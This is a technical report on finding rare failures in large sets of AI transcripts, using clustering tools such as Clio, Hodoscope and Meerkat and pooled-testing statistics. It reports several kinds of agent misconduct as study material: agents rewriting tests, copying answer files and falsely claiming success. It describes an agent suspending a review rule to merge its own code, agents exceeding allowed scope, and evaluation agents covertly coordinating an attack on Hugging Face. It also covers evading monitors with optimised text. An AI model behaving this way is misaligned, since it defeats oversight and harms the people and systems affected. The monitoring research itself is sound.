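Anthropic's staff compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries by hand, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, though usually not the more harmful ones. They also found that, on average, about 3% of a cluster's members did not clearly belong there. The researchers then generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%, partly because Claude tended to avoid such material and some of the topics overlapped.

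These tests show that Clio sorts conversations by topic quite well, but not how many rare failures an analyst would find with it. The average topic made up 5% of the first artificial set, 500 times the failure rate in the running example. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Summaries of summaries

Clio gives a broad view of many users. Anthropic looks more closely at each one with hierarchical summarization, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer (*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, 2025). A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so a model can then write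 a report on all of them, usually about a single user's activity. The report breaks this activity down by type, assigns a level of harm, and cites representative interactions.

A reviewer reads the report first and, if it suggests a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model that flagged the user also selected the cited interactions, so they will tend to support its conclusion.

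Safety staff compared the summaries of single interactions, from both deliberate attacks and real use, with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries as at least "mostly" accurate, which allowed for minor deficiencies, and 98% as sufficiently complete. The reports on users are harder to check because they contain inferences about patterns that no single interaction can confirm. Sumers and colleagues found these reports highly reliable in practice but give no figure.

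Reviewers open the original interactions only when a report suggests harm, so nobody checks a report that wrongly clears a user. Each report is in effect one verdict on a pool of hundreds of interactions, and dilution can hide one harmful request among 300 ordinary ones. Instructing the model to flag overt harm of any kind, including harms not on its list, reduces this risk somewhat and led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

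### Comparing groups of agents

A reviewer who doesn't know what a new kind of failure looks like can still notice that one model does something the others don't. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool built on this idea. The tool splits each agent run into single actions, such as one command. A model describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose, and leaves out file and project names. The tool then embeds these descriptions and places them on a two-dimensional map.

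For each group of runs g, such as all the runs by one model, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each point x of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the K − 1 other groups:

Δ(x) = f_g(x) − [sum of the other groups' densities at x] / (K − 1).

Where Δ is high, the group does something that the others rarely do. The map shows these regions in red, and the reviewer clicks on points to read the actions behind them. The tool also makes a reading list, starting with the action where Δ is highest. To choose each later action, it multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, and picks the action with the highest product. This stops the list from repeatedly showing the same behaviour.

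Zhong and colleagues tested the list on three sets of coding tasks in which they knew how agents had cheated. In Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents could look up the correct code in a project's history. The tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution, and agents rewrote the tests to pass them. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first case of cheating, averaged over ten runs.

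| Test | Groups compared | Share of cheating actions | Reads with Hodoscope | Reads in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and 14 other models | 17.3% of 940 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible and on ordinary tasks | 1.1% of 26,375 | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder and four other models | 3.3% of 4,006 | 3 | 29 |

The list therefore cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The flaw in Commit0 was new, and after the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A monitor might well have missed this kind of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through the project history on SWE-bench, the model called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they described the trick.

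The factor of 6 to 23 applies only to finding the first example. Among the first 20 actions on the ImpossibleBench list, an average of 1.2 were cheating, compared with 0.2 in random order. That is still few, but the list is designed to cover other behaviours after including an example of one, and a reviewer who has seen one way of cheating can search for more examples of it.

Rarity is a bigger problem. Even on ImpossibleBench, cheating made up about one action in 90. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The method also depends on a good comparison, because Δ can't reveal cheating that is equally common in every group. When the researchers ranked the ImpossibleBench actions without comparing groups, the first case of cheating came at position 62 instead of 4.

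### Violations spread over many transcripts

Someone who wants ransomware might ask for a script that encrypts files in one conversation and a payment notice in another, and each request could be innocent on its own. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) presents Meerkat, a system designed to find sets of transcripts that break a rule only in combination. Meerkat embeds the transcripts and arranges them in nested clusters. An AI agent then gets the transcripts, the clusters and a rule in plain language, such as that nobody should be able to combine the answers to do harm. The agent surveys the clusters, opens the transcripts that look promising and compares them. Its instructions describe clusters as "navigation aids rather than proof". It then gives an overall verdict, a suspicion score for each transcript, and cited evidence that a person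 can check.

In the main test, each case contained six requests that together served a harmful purpose, hidden among harmless ones. The smaller cases had about 120 transcripts and the larger ones about 600. The researchers ranked the transcripts by suspicion and scored each ranking by its average precision. To calculate this, they found the share of harmful transcripts among those ranked at least as high as each harmful transcript, then averaged these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.05 in the smaller cases and 0.01 in the larger.

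| Misuse and transcripts per case | Model | Meerkat | Agent without clusters | One transcript at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 |
| Cyber, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 |
| Cyber, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 |
| Cyber, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | not reported |
| Biological, 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 |
| Biological, 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | not reported |
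| Biological, 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 |
| Biological, 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | not reported |

Judging one transcript at a time did little better than chance in most of these settings, and Meerkat beat it in every setting with figures for both. The clusters' contribution is less clear. The agent without clusters did far better than Meerkat in two of the cyber settings, although the paper claims that Meerkat outperforms plain agents in all settings.

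Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of clustering more cleanly. The researchers used a statistical method to estimate, from an ordinary monitor's scores, how likely each transcript was to be harmful. They then raised the estimates for transcripts in clusters that looked suspicious based on their size and their members' similarity and scores. Average precision rose from 0.020 to 0.130 in the larger cyber cases and from 0.150 to 0.383 in the smaller ones. The monitor's raw scores alone reached 0.036 and 0.173. Clusters therefore seem to help when a failure is spread over several similar transcripts, though at 0.130 a person would still read roughly seven harmless transcripts for each harmful one.

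Grouping helps less when one transcript is enough to prove the failure. With Qwen3.5 and 100 transcripts per case, Meerkat scored 0.887 on ImpossibleBench, against 0.793 for single judgements. On TRACE, another collection of coding agents that cheat, it scored 0.481 against 0.521. Its verdict can also change from one run to the next, so a single clean verdict is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. On a hard cyber case, GPT-5.4 ranked the transcripts better than chance in one run out of ten at its lowest reasoning setting and in five out of ten at its highest.

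### Which key to group by

The grouping key is the trait that outputs in a cluster share, such as topic or user. The choice of key determines which failures end up in the same cluster.

| Key | A failure it can reveal | A failure it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Many accounts that produce the same spam | One user's harmful project, split over several topics |
| User | Click fraud, or a harmful task cut into small pieces | One person who works through many accounts |
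| Task or test | A leaked answer key | A bad habit that shows up once in each of many tasks |
| Model version | A trick that only the newest model uses | Behaviour that all versions share |
| Agent run | A step that is harmful only because of an earlier one | A small fault that recurs once in every run |
| Time | A sudden change after an update | Misuse that has gone on at the same level for months |

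The spam accounts that Clio found would have been hard to spot by user, because each account showed only ordinary requests for keywords. Click fraud is easier to spot by user, because grouping by topic would put the fraudulent clicks in a large cluster about website testing, along with the clicks of people who really are testing websites.

Stein and colleagues audited 364 successful runs by the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a command line, and their most striking result came from grouping the runs by task. On one task, all four successful runs began with real research, then read a file containing the expected answer and submitted that answer. On another, all five wrote down the correct result without doing the analysis. The entry's own software had supplied the file, and apparently the second answer as well. One such run might look like a lucky guess,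 but the repetition across nine runs on two tasks makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Repetition can also expose faults that do no obvious damage. *Taxi* (2026) describes a cluster of steps in which agents tried to use a tool, failed several times and gave up. The agents often completed their tasks some other way, so nobody looking at the results would have noticed that the tool had never been installed. In another cluster, agents went beyond what the user had allowed them to investigate.

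Other failures depend on the order of events within a run. For example, the coding agent mentioned earlier suspended a review rule while it merged its own code. Changing a rule and merging code are both ordinary steps, but their sequence reveals the failure. Hodoscope treats every action separately, so it would probably place those steps in different parts of its map.

Grouping outputs by time is most useful when reviewers expect something to change. Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen risks in computer-use conversations after it launched that feature in October 2024, and in political conversations in the months before that year's US elections.

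Reviewers can split transcripts by source and then cluster each group by content. For agents that operate a phone, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) clusters the failures of agents that use the screen separately from those of agents that type commands, so that problems specific to one interface form their own clusters.

The algorithm can group transcripts only by what their summaries contain. When Zhong and colleagues embedded the raw actions instead of descriptions, the first case of cheating on SWE-bench appeared at position 31 instead of 3, probably because actions then clustered by the vocabulary of each project. Leaving out project names suited the search for cheating, but it would be wrong for a review meant to find agents working on projects they should not touch. Summarising accounts for most of the cost, so it makes sense to record several aspects of each transcript at once and group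 the results in different ways.

### What clustering hides

If the ten failures in the stock of 100,000 are unrelated, sorting the stock into 1,000 clusters of 100 will usually put each failure among 99 harmless transcripts, because k-means assigns every transcript to a cluster. If a model names the cluster after reading ten of its members, it has a 90% chance of not reading the failure. Even if it does read the failure, a good title will describe the 99 harmless transcripts.

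A failure unusual enough to stand alone can still go unread. In one example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), agents decided whether to grant access, and the method clustered the answers from 98 runs into a group of 58, a group of 37, and three single answers. A model named each cluster from a sample of three, so any particular run in the largest group had about a 5% chance of influencing its name. The analysis then treated the three single answers as negligible. That may be fine for improving an agent's usual performance, but in access control, a safety reviewer should first read any answer unlike all the others.

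Summaries can also hide failures. In systems that embed summaries, a detail missing from the summary affects neither the transcript's position nor the name of its cluster. If 2% of summaries lacked something essential, as in the test by Sumers and colleagues, this would hide only 0.2 of the ten failures on average, provided that failures were summarised as accurately as other transcripts. They may not be, because an agent that oversells its work writes a confident closing message, and a summariser that relies on this message will repeat the false claim. Zhong and colleagues guard against one version of this problem by telling the model to check error signals and never to describe a failed action as a success.

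Users can also evade grouping on purpose. Stein and colleagues attacked their own system by adding 250 tokens of optimised text to each transcript of a cyber campaign, which scattered the transcripts over unrelated clusters. Average precision in ten cases dropped from 0.10 to 0.01, no better than a random ranking. This attack requires access to the embedding model, so developers have good reason to keep theirs private. A cruder disguise, presenting each request as coursework or something similarly innocent, still halved average precision to 0.05.

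Cluster titles can also mislead. In the manual check of Clio, 99% of titles were accurate for ordinary conversations and 96% for flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged clusters were usually too vague about the type of harm. A reviewer who scans 1,000 titles and opens only the alarming ones will skip a harmful cluster if its title is bland.

*ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosing why agents fail, includes a test for this. A model accepts a group's description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. Otherwise the group stays unresolved. This rules out descriptions that are too narrow to cover every member or so vague that they also cover similar failures outside the group. The same test would suit clusters of ordinary transcripts, although a person, or more likely a model, would have to check the description against every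 transcript in the cluster.

Developers should also be careful when turning clusters into instructions for a monitor. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from their maps and added them to a monitor's prompt. This helped two weaker models, but at a false alarm rate of 5%, the sensitivity of GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.86 to 0.58, perhaps because the examples led it to check mainly for those tricks.

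### Which members to read

Reviewers can rarely read a whole cluster, so they have to choose which transcripts to read. The transcripts nearest the centre are the most typical and show what most of the cluster is about. Two or three of them are enough to check the cluster's title, and they will probably also show if the cluster consists mainly of failures. They are almost useless for finding a lone failure, which is unlikely to be typical of the harmless transcripts around it.

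Most outliers are odd for harmless reasons, such as a rare language or a garbled file, which makes lone failures hard to find among them. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, a list that spread its picks as widely as possible over the map reached the first case of cheating after 11, 149 and 40 actions on average, later than random order in all three tests. The results varied a lot between runs. A list that also favoured the densest regions took 1, 62 and 4 actions. Ranking actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters of the other groups took 4, 20 and 87, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the best settings.

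These results favour typical members over outliers, but only for cheating common enough to form its own dense regions. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts may not form such a region, and nobody has tested whether outliers would then be the better choice. Until someone does, a monitor's suspicion score is probably a better way to choose transcripts from a large, harmless-looking cluster than distance from its centre.

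Only randomly chosen transcripts support conclusions about the unread ones in a cluster, so reviewers should record which transcripts they drew at random and which they chose because they looked suspicious. If 30% of a large cluster are failures, five random reads have an 83% chance of including at least one. But if all five are clean, the cluster's failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Five reads from one cluster also reveal less about the whole collection than five reads from different clusters would.

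Once reviewers have found a cluster of failures, they should also read the most similar outputs outside it. Clio put about 3% of conversations in the wrong cluster, and the boundary between two similar clusters is often arbitrary. If the outputs outside are also failures, the problem extends beyond the cluster. If they are harmless, comparing them with the failures shows what sets the failures apart, which a developer needs to know to write a better rule for the monitor.

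## When failures come in clumps

When reviewers find one failure in a cluster, they have reason to expect more nearby. Most of the calculations so far assumed that each transcript fails with probability p, independently of the others, which is often wrong for transcripts of the same AI system. Clumping reduces what reviewers learn from a sample, but it also reduces the work of opening pools, and it can let a single wrong pool verdict hide every failure in the stock.

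### Why failures share a cause

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make others fail too. Developers also start many conversations from the same prompt template, so a badly worded instruction in the template affects all of them. A faulty tool or test also affects every run that uses it. On the command-line benchmark described earlier, for instance, the model apparently copied answers that the entry's own software had supplied in nine runs on two tasks.

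A long agent run can produce a clump by itself, because the agent keeps building on its earlier steps. If it wrongly concludes at step 50 that it is allowed to delete files, it may act on that conclusion for the next 500 steps. Reviewers who split the run into segments will then find the same failure in many of them. Users also cause clumps. In the public coding sessions mentioned earlier, one person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion.

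Agents that can communicate may also spread a failure from one run to another. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

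The failures had several shared causes. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents also shared a false belief about how the evaluation would score them. Most of them ran on the same unreleased model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Contact between the agents also contributed. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

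The counts are approximate, because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the communication. It also studied only agents that had taken part in the exchange, so its figures don't show how the others behaved. Still, the failures were clearly concentrated in one group. If 700 of 1,200 agents joined, ten random transcripts from this group would almost certainly include an attacker, while a very large sample from other evaluations could have missed the incident.

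### What clustered reads are worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two transcripts from the same cluster are than two drawn at random. If one transcript is a failure, the chance that another from its cluster is also a failure is

p + ρ(1 − p).

At ρ = 0, the chance that a failure's neighbour also fails is just p, so the cluster makes no difference. At ρ = 1, the transcripts in a cluster either all fail or are all harmless. When failures are rare, the chance is very close to ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 about half of a failure's neighbours are failures too. If all ten failures in the stock of 100,000 came from one cluster of 20, for example, ρ would be about 0.47. For comparison, a meta-analysis cited in *Correlation Improves Group Testing* found that a person with COVID-19 had, on average, a 16.6% chance of infecting any given member of their household.

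Suppose reviewers read m transcripts from each of several clusters, n transcripts in total. Count each failure as 1 and each harmless transcript as 0, so that a single read has variance p(1 − p). Within a cluster, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of reads also adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of failures found in one cluster is therefore

m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

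If the clusters are independent of one another, their variances add up, and the estimated failure rate has variance

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Without clustering, the variance of the estimated failure rate would be p(1 − p)/n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of reads. Clustering multiplies this variance by a factor called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent reads that would give an equally precise estimate.

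With 20 transcripts per cluster and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 2,000 reads give about as much information as 190 independent ones. If reviewers find no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/190, or about 1.6%, instead of 0.15%. Among 100,000 transcripts, that bound allows almost 1,600 failures instead of 150.

The design effect is exact for the variance, but the bound also depends on how failures are spread within clusters. If about half of the transcripts in every affected cluster are failures, the exact bound is 1.5%. If half of the clusters are uniform and the transcripts in the other half fail independently, ρ is still 0.5 but the bound is about 0.3%. The design effect is therefore the cautious choice. Reviewers can avoid the problem by reading only one transcript per cluster, which makes m − 1 zero.

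### Ten papers that count as two

The same arithmetic applies when AI agents produce the evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses plans to let AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe. It warns that people might combine many results as if they were independent. For example, ten papers might each suggest that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, together they provide much weaker evidence than they seem to. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5, and the ten papers would count as fewer than two independent ones.

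Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlation: agents share weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share assumptions and techniques. They argue that the similarities between agents may make AI research more correlated than human research. Agents can also produce far more papers, which makes hidden dependencies harder to spot. The correlation can change suddenly, for instance if a new model has an ability that many earlier experiments assumed it lacked. A group of papers can also depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and ρ would not reveal this because it compares only pairs.

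The paper supports this with reasoning and the example of the ten papers, but doesn't measure how correlated the outputs of agents or humans are. It does cite error rates, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claiming in 29% of samples to have completed such a task. These figures show that models make serious errors, but not that their errors coincide more often than people's do. Human errors can be highly correlated too. The paper notes that physicists in the 19th century widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light.

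Still, the argument is plausible, because two human research teams differ in ways that two copies of a model do not. The shared false belief in the Hugging Face case is consistent with it, but those agents were exchanging messages, so it's unclear what each would have believed on its own. A better test would give the same research questions to several separate agents and several human teams, then compare how often members of each group make the same mistake as each other.

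### Why pools cost less

When failures clump, reviewers using Dorfman's procedure save work by filling each pool from a single cluster, because the failures then share a few pools. In random pools, ten failures usually make ten pools positive, and reviewers have to read 100 transcripts in each.

The beta-binomial model shows how much this saves. It gives every cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and lets transcripts fail independently at that rate. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* cites earlier work that used this model for infections. With M = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that a pool of k from one cluster contains no failure is the product of the terms

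1 − pM/(M + i), for i = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

Each term is the chance that the next transcript is harmless, given that all the previous ones were. The terms get closer to 1 because every harmless transcript makes it more likely that the whole cluster is clean. At ρ = 0.5, M is 1, and the product becomes (1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)…(1 − p/k). When p is small, the chance of at least one failure is then close to

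p × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k).

For k = 100, the sum is about 5.2. At p = 0.0001, a pool therefore contains a failure with probability about 0.0005, compared with 0.01 for a random pool. The 100,000 transcripts still need 1,000 pool verdicts, but reviewers then read an average of 52 transcripts in total across all positive pools. This reduces the total from 1,995 checks to about 1,050.

In this model, a stock contains ten failures on average. More than half of stocks would contain none, and an affected pool would contain about 19. If a stock has exactly ten failures, all in one pool of 100, the review takes 1,100 checks in total.

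The table shows how the same correlation hurts a sample but helps a pool. The sample consists of 2,000 reads, 20 from each cluster. Each pool holds 100 transcripts from a single cluster, and its verdict is correct.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no failures | Checks with pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,995 |
| 0.01 | 1,681 | 0.18% | 1,691 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 0.43% | 1,229 |
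| 0.5 | 190 | 1.6% | 1,052 |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 1,010 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 saves about 300 checks. Clumping also makes larger pools more efficient, because a pool can grow without becoming much more likely to contain a failure. At ρ = 0.5, pools of 1,000 would take only about 175 checks, compared with more than 9,600 for random pools. The saving is smaller for text because someone still has to look at every transcript. With the joint reports described earlier, which take 0.2 reads per pool and 0.005 per transcript, pools of 100 take about 750 reads in total instead of 1,695, and 500 of these are spent glancing at each transcript.

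*Lessons from applied large-scale pooling of 133,816 SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR tests* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in five months of pooled COVID-19 tests at a hospital in Jerusalem. The laboratory pooled samples in the order they arrived, so family members and roommates were often in the same pool. About 1.7% of the samples in pools of eight were positive. If infections had been independent, 12.8% of these pools would have tested positive, but only 9.3% did. One test therefore covered 4.59 samples on average, instead of the 3.96 that Dorfman's formula predicts. More than a quarter of the positive pools contained at least two infected samples, whereas about 6% would be expected for pools of eight if infections were independent.

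Some of this clumping may have come from changes over time rather than from households. The weekly infection rate among pooled samples ranged from 0 to 7.8%, and samples from a week with many infections are more alike than samples from different weeks. Transcripts would clump in the same way if a model update caused a burst of failures.

Correlation also changes the best pool size. *Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions* (2023) compared pool sizes for batches of 80 samples. Pools of eight covered 4.38 samples per test and pools of ten covered 4.48, while a model that assumes independence predicted 4.04 for pools of eight. Changing the pool size therefore added much less than the correlation itself.

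### One wrong verdict can hide everything

Suppose all ten failures are in one pool, and the pool verdict has a sensitivity of 0.7. Reviewers then miss all ten with probability 0.3. If each failure is in a different pool and the misses are independent, they miss all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. The opened pools contain seven failures on average in both cases, but when all ten are in one pool, the number is always either ten or zero.

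This comparison assumes that ten failures are no easier to notice in a pool than one. Daon, Huppert and Obolski (2021), in *An accurate model for SARS-CoV-2 pooled RT-PCR test errors*, tested that assumption for COVID-19. They used data from an earlier study that had retested every sample separately, whatever the pool result. In 128 pools, at least one sample turned out to be positive:

| Positive samples in the pool | Pools | Missed by the pool test |
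|---|---|---|
| One | 66 | 24 (36%) |
| Two or more | 62 | 5 (8%) |

The odds of a positive pool result were about 6.4 times higher with several positive samples than with one (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 23.4). Daon and colleagues therefore propose that every positive sample has its own chance of triggering the test. Leaving false alarms aside, a pool with f failures and a sensitivity of s to each one is missed with probability

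(1 − s)^f.

Under this rule, reviewers miss a pool with ten failures only about six times in a million. Otherwise, they open it and find all ten at once. In a random pool, a rare failure is usually the only one, so the chance of missing it stays at about 30%. In a pool from one cluster with ρ = 0.5, the chance of missing a failure drops to about 0.4%.

Barak and colleagues observed another advantage of shared pools. Some samples, which they call "hitchhikers", contained so little virus that the pool test should have missed them, but a stronger sample in the same pool caused the laboratory to retest every sample in it. A pool of transcripts could work the same way if one blatant failure leads a person to read the whole pool, including the subtle failures.

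Unlike virus in a pooled sample, a failure may not always be easier to detect when a pool contains more of it. If an agent takes the same forbidden shortcut in every transcript of a pool, a reader may assume that the shortcut is part of the task, and a model that summarises the pool may likewise describe it as the usual procedure. If the checker doesn't recognise a failure, it is no more likely to catch ten copies than one. Spreading the copies over ten pools doesn't help much either if the checker has the same blind spot in every pool. The 0.000006 chance of missing all ten therefore holds only if the misses are independent. For failures with a common cause, the real figure could be far closer to 0.3.

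Developers can test whether repeated failures make a pool more likely to be flagged by adding one, three or ten failures of the same kind to otherwise harmless pools and comparing how often the checker flags each type of pool. If it flags pools with ten failures no more often than pools with one, they should plan on having only one chance per pool to catch that kind of failure.

### Similar, random or mixed pools

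Reviewers can fill a pool with transcripts from a single cluster (a similar pool), with transcripts chosen at random regardless of cluster (a random pool), or with at most one transcript from each cluster (a deliberately mixed pool).

Random and mixed pools give nearly the same results in the running example, because a random pool rarely contains more than one of the ten failures. Deliberate mixing matters more when the pools are much larger. Random pools require shuffling the transcripts first, since logs usually list them by time, user or task. A team that takes the next 100 transcripts from a log unintentionally creates a pool of similar transcripts.

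The table uses the earlier example, in which seven of the ten failures are of one kind and each of the other three is the only one of its kind. It assumes that the seven come from one cluster, that pools hold 100 transcripts, and that a pool with one failure is flagged with probability 0.7. It leaves out false alarms and readers' mistakes. In the last column, every failure has its own chance of triggering the verdict, as in Daon and colleagues' model.

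| | Mixed pools | Similar pools, one chance per pool | Similar pools, one chance per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, on average | 1,700 | 1,280 | 1,310 |
| Failures in opened pools, on average | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of opening all pools with failures | 3% | 24% | 34% |
| Chance of finding every kind | 34% | 24% | 34% |

Similar pools give a better chance of finding every failure under either assumption, because only four verdicts have to be right instead of the ten that mixed pools require. That chance is still at most about a third, since each of the three single failures depends on one verdict. Reviewers who must find every failure need a much more sensitive check, however they fill their pools.

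Mixed pools are better for finding one example of each kind of failure when all the failures in a pool share a single chance of being detected. Mixing then gives the seven related failures seven separate chances, and reviewers need to find only one of the seven. If each failure has its own chance however the pools are made up, mixing adds about 390 checks without this benefit.

Mixed pools are safer for estimating the failure rate. Reviewers can divide the number of failures found by 0.7, and the estimate will typically be off by about two failures. With similar pools and one chance per pool, the typical error is almost five. If several failures make a pool easier to flag, the count varies less, but dividing by 0.7 would give an average of 13 failures instead of ten. Reviewers who estimate the rate from similar pools therefore need to know how sensitivity rises with the number of failures.

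*Correlation Improves Group Testing* proves more generally that similar pools are more sensitive than random ones when infections are rare. Its model averages the amount of virus in a pool, so a second positive sample always makes detection easier. Similar pools may also need more tests, contrary to earlier studies, because the laboratory opens pools that it would otherwise have missed. Suppose a check never notices one failure in a pool but always notices two or more. If ten failures were spread across random pools, reviewers would usually do 1,000 checks and find nothing. If all ten were in one similar pool, reviewers would do 1,100 checks and find them all.

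For this reason, the paper counts positive cases found per test instead of people screened per test. It also simulates an epidemic among 10,000 people, with 40,000 tests for 100 days. A planner who ignores correlation would conclude that screening can't work and order a lockdown. One who accounts for the tendency of neighbours and classmates to share pools would screen everyone every five days, with about 3,200 infections. Deliberately pooling households together makes it possible to screen every four days and reduces infections to about 2,500. *Statistical Modeling for Practical Pooled Testing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) similarly measures missed cases per sample as well as tests per sample, so a method can't look efficient just because it overlooks infections.

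### Designs that use the correlation

Reviewers who know how failures clump can find them with fewer verdicts. The counting bound for ten failures anywhere among 100,000 transcripts was 144 yes/no verdicts. If reviewers know that all ten are in the same cluster, out of 1,000 clusters of 100, there are far fewer possibilities and the bound drops to 54. If they know that the ten failures are consecutive in the log, it drops to 17.

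*Fundamental Limits of Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Markovian Correlation* (2025) studies a less extreme version of that last case, in which the state of each item in a sequence depends on the one before. This model suits the segments of a long agent run. The paper shows that designs made for independent items waste tests on such sequences. Its method fixes all pools in advance, then decides about each item separately, and needs at most about 1.44 times the theoretical minimum number of tests.

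Other methods use connections between items. *Group Testing with Correlation under Edge-Faulty Graphs* (2022) represents people and their contacts as a network in which close contacts are more likely to share an infection. For AI agents, a developer could build such a network from records of which agents exchanged messages or used the same files. *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs* (2024) drops the assumption that failures spread by contact and can use any known statistical pattern, so it would also cover failures caused by a shared template or a faulty tool.

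In practice, nobody knows the full pattern, and p and ρ alone don't determine how many checks are needed. At ρ = 0.5, pools of 100 from one cluster need about 1,020 checks if half of the transcripts in each affected cluster are failures. The beta-binomial model gives 1,052. The total rises to about 1,500 if half of the clusters are completely uniform and the transcripts in the rest fail independently. In *Distributionally Robust Group Testing with Correlation Information*, Long, Qi and colleagues (2026) address this uncertainty with a version of Dorfman's procedure that takes failure rates and the correlations between pairs as inputs. It chooses pools that limit both tests and errors even if the rest of the pattern is unfavourable.

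When failures are rare, a wrong guess about how correlated they are has little effect on the number of checks that pooling needs. Pooling needs the most checks when every failure lands in a different pool. In the running example, that takes 2,000 checks, only five more than if failures were independent. *On Accelerated Testing for COVID-19 Using Group Testing* (2020) calculated the worst case for groups of four at several infection rates, and its two strategies still needed far fewer tests than individual testing. A wrong guess does more harm with samples, where ignoring a correlation of 0.5 made the upper bound ten times too low.

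Clumping also matters after reviewers find a failure and want to check related transcripts. *Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics* considers a similar problem, testing up to 100 contacts of an infected person. In its simulations, an infected person infects 2.5 others on average, but about 72% infect nobody. Its method chooses pool sizes to suit this uneven pattern and can use two sizes within one group of contacts. If failures clumped this way, one reliable verdict on all the related transcripts together would usually clear them, and reviewers would need to look further only in the remaining cases.

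### Estimating ρ from a few failures

ρ is close to the share of a rare failure's neighbours that are also failures, so reviewers who find a failure in a random sample can estimate ρ by reading a few random neighbours from the same cluster. For example, if they find five failures in different clusters and read ten neighbours of each, they might find no further failures in four clusters and eight in the fifth. The estimate is then 8/50, or 0.16, but without the fifth cluster it would be zero. The precision depends mainly on the number of affected clusters, so reading more neighbours in the same five would hardly improve it.

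The way reviewers found the failures can also bias estimates of clumping. A monitor that recognises only one kind of failure will flag many similar transcripts and make failures look more clumped than they are. If reviewers discovered a cluster because it contained many flags, estimates based on its neighbours will also be too high.

Testing whether failures clump at all is easier. Suppose reviewers know of ten failures, and 1,000 users have 100 transcripts each. If failures were independent, the chance that at least two came from the same user would be about 4%, and the chance that at least three did would be about 1 in 8,000. Two failures from one user therefore suggest clumping, and three are strong evidence of it. Real users differ in how much they use a system, so reviewers should assign the failures to random transcripts many times and count how often a clump at least as large as the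 observed one appears. They should also choose the grouping before looking at the failures, since ten failures will nearly always have something in common.

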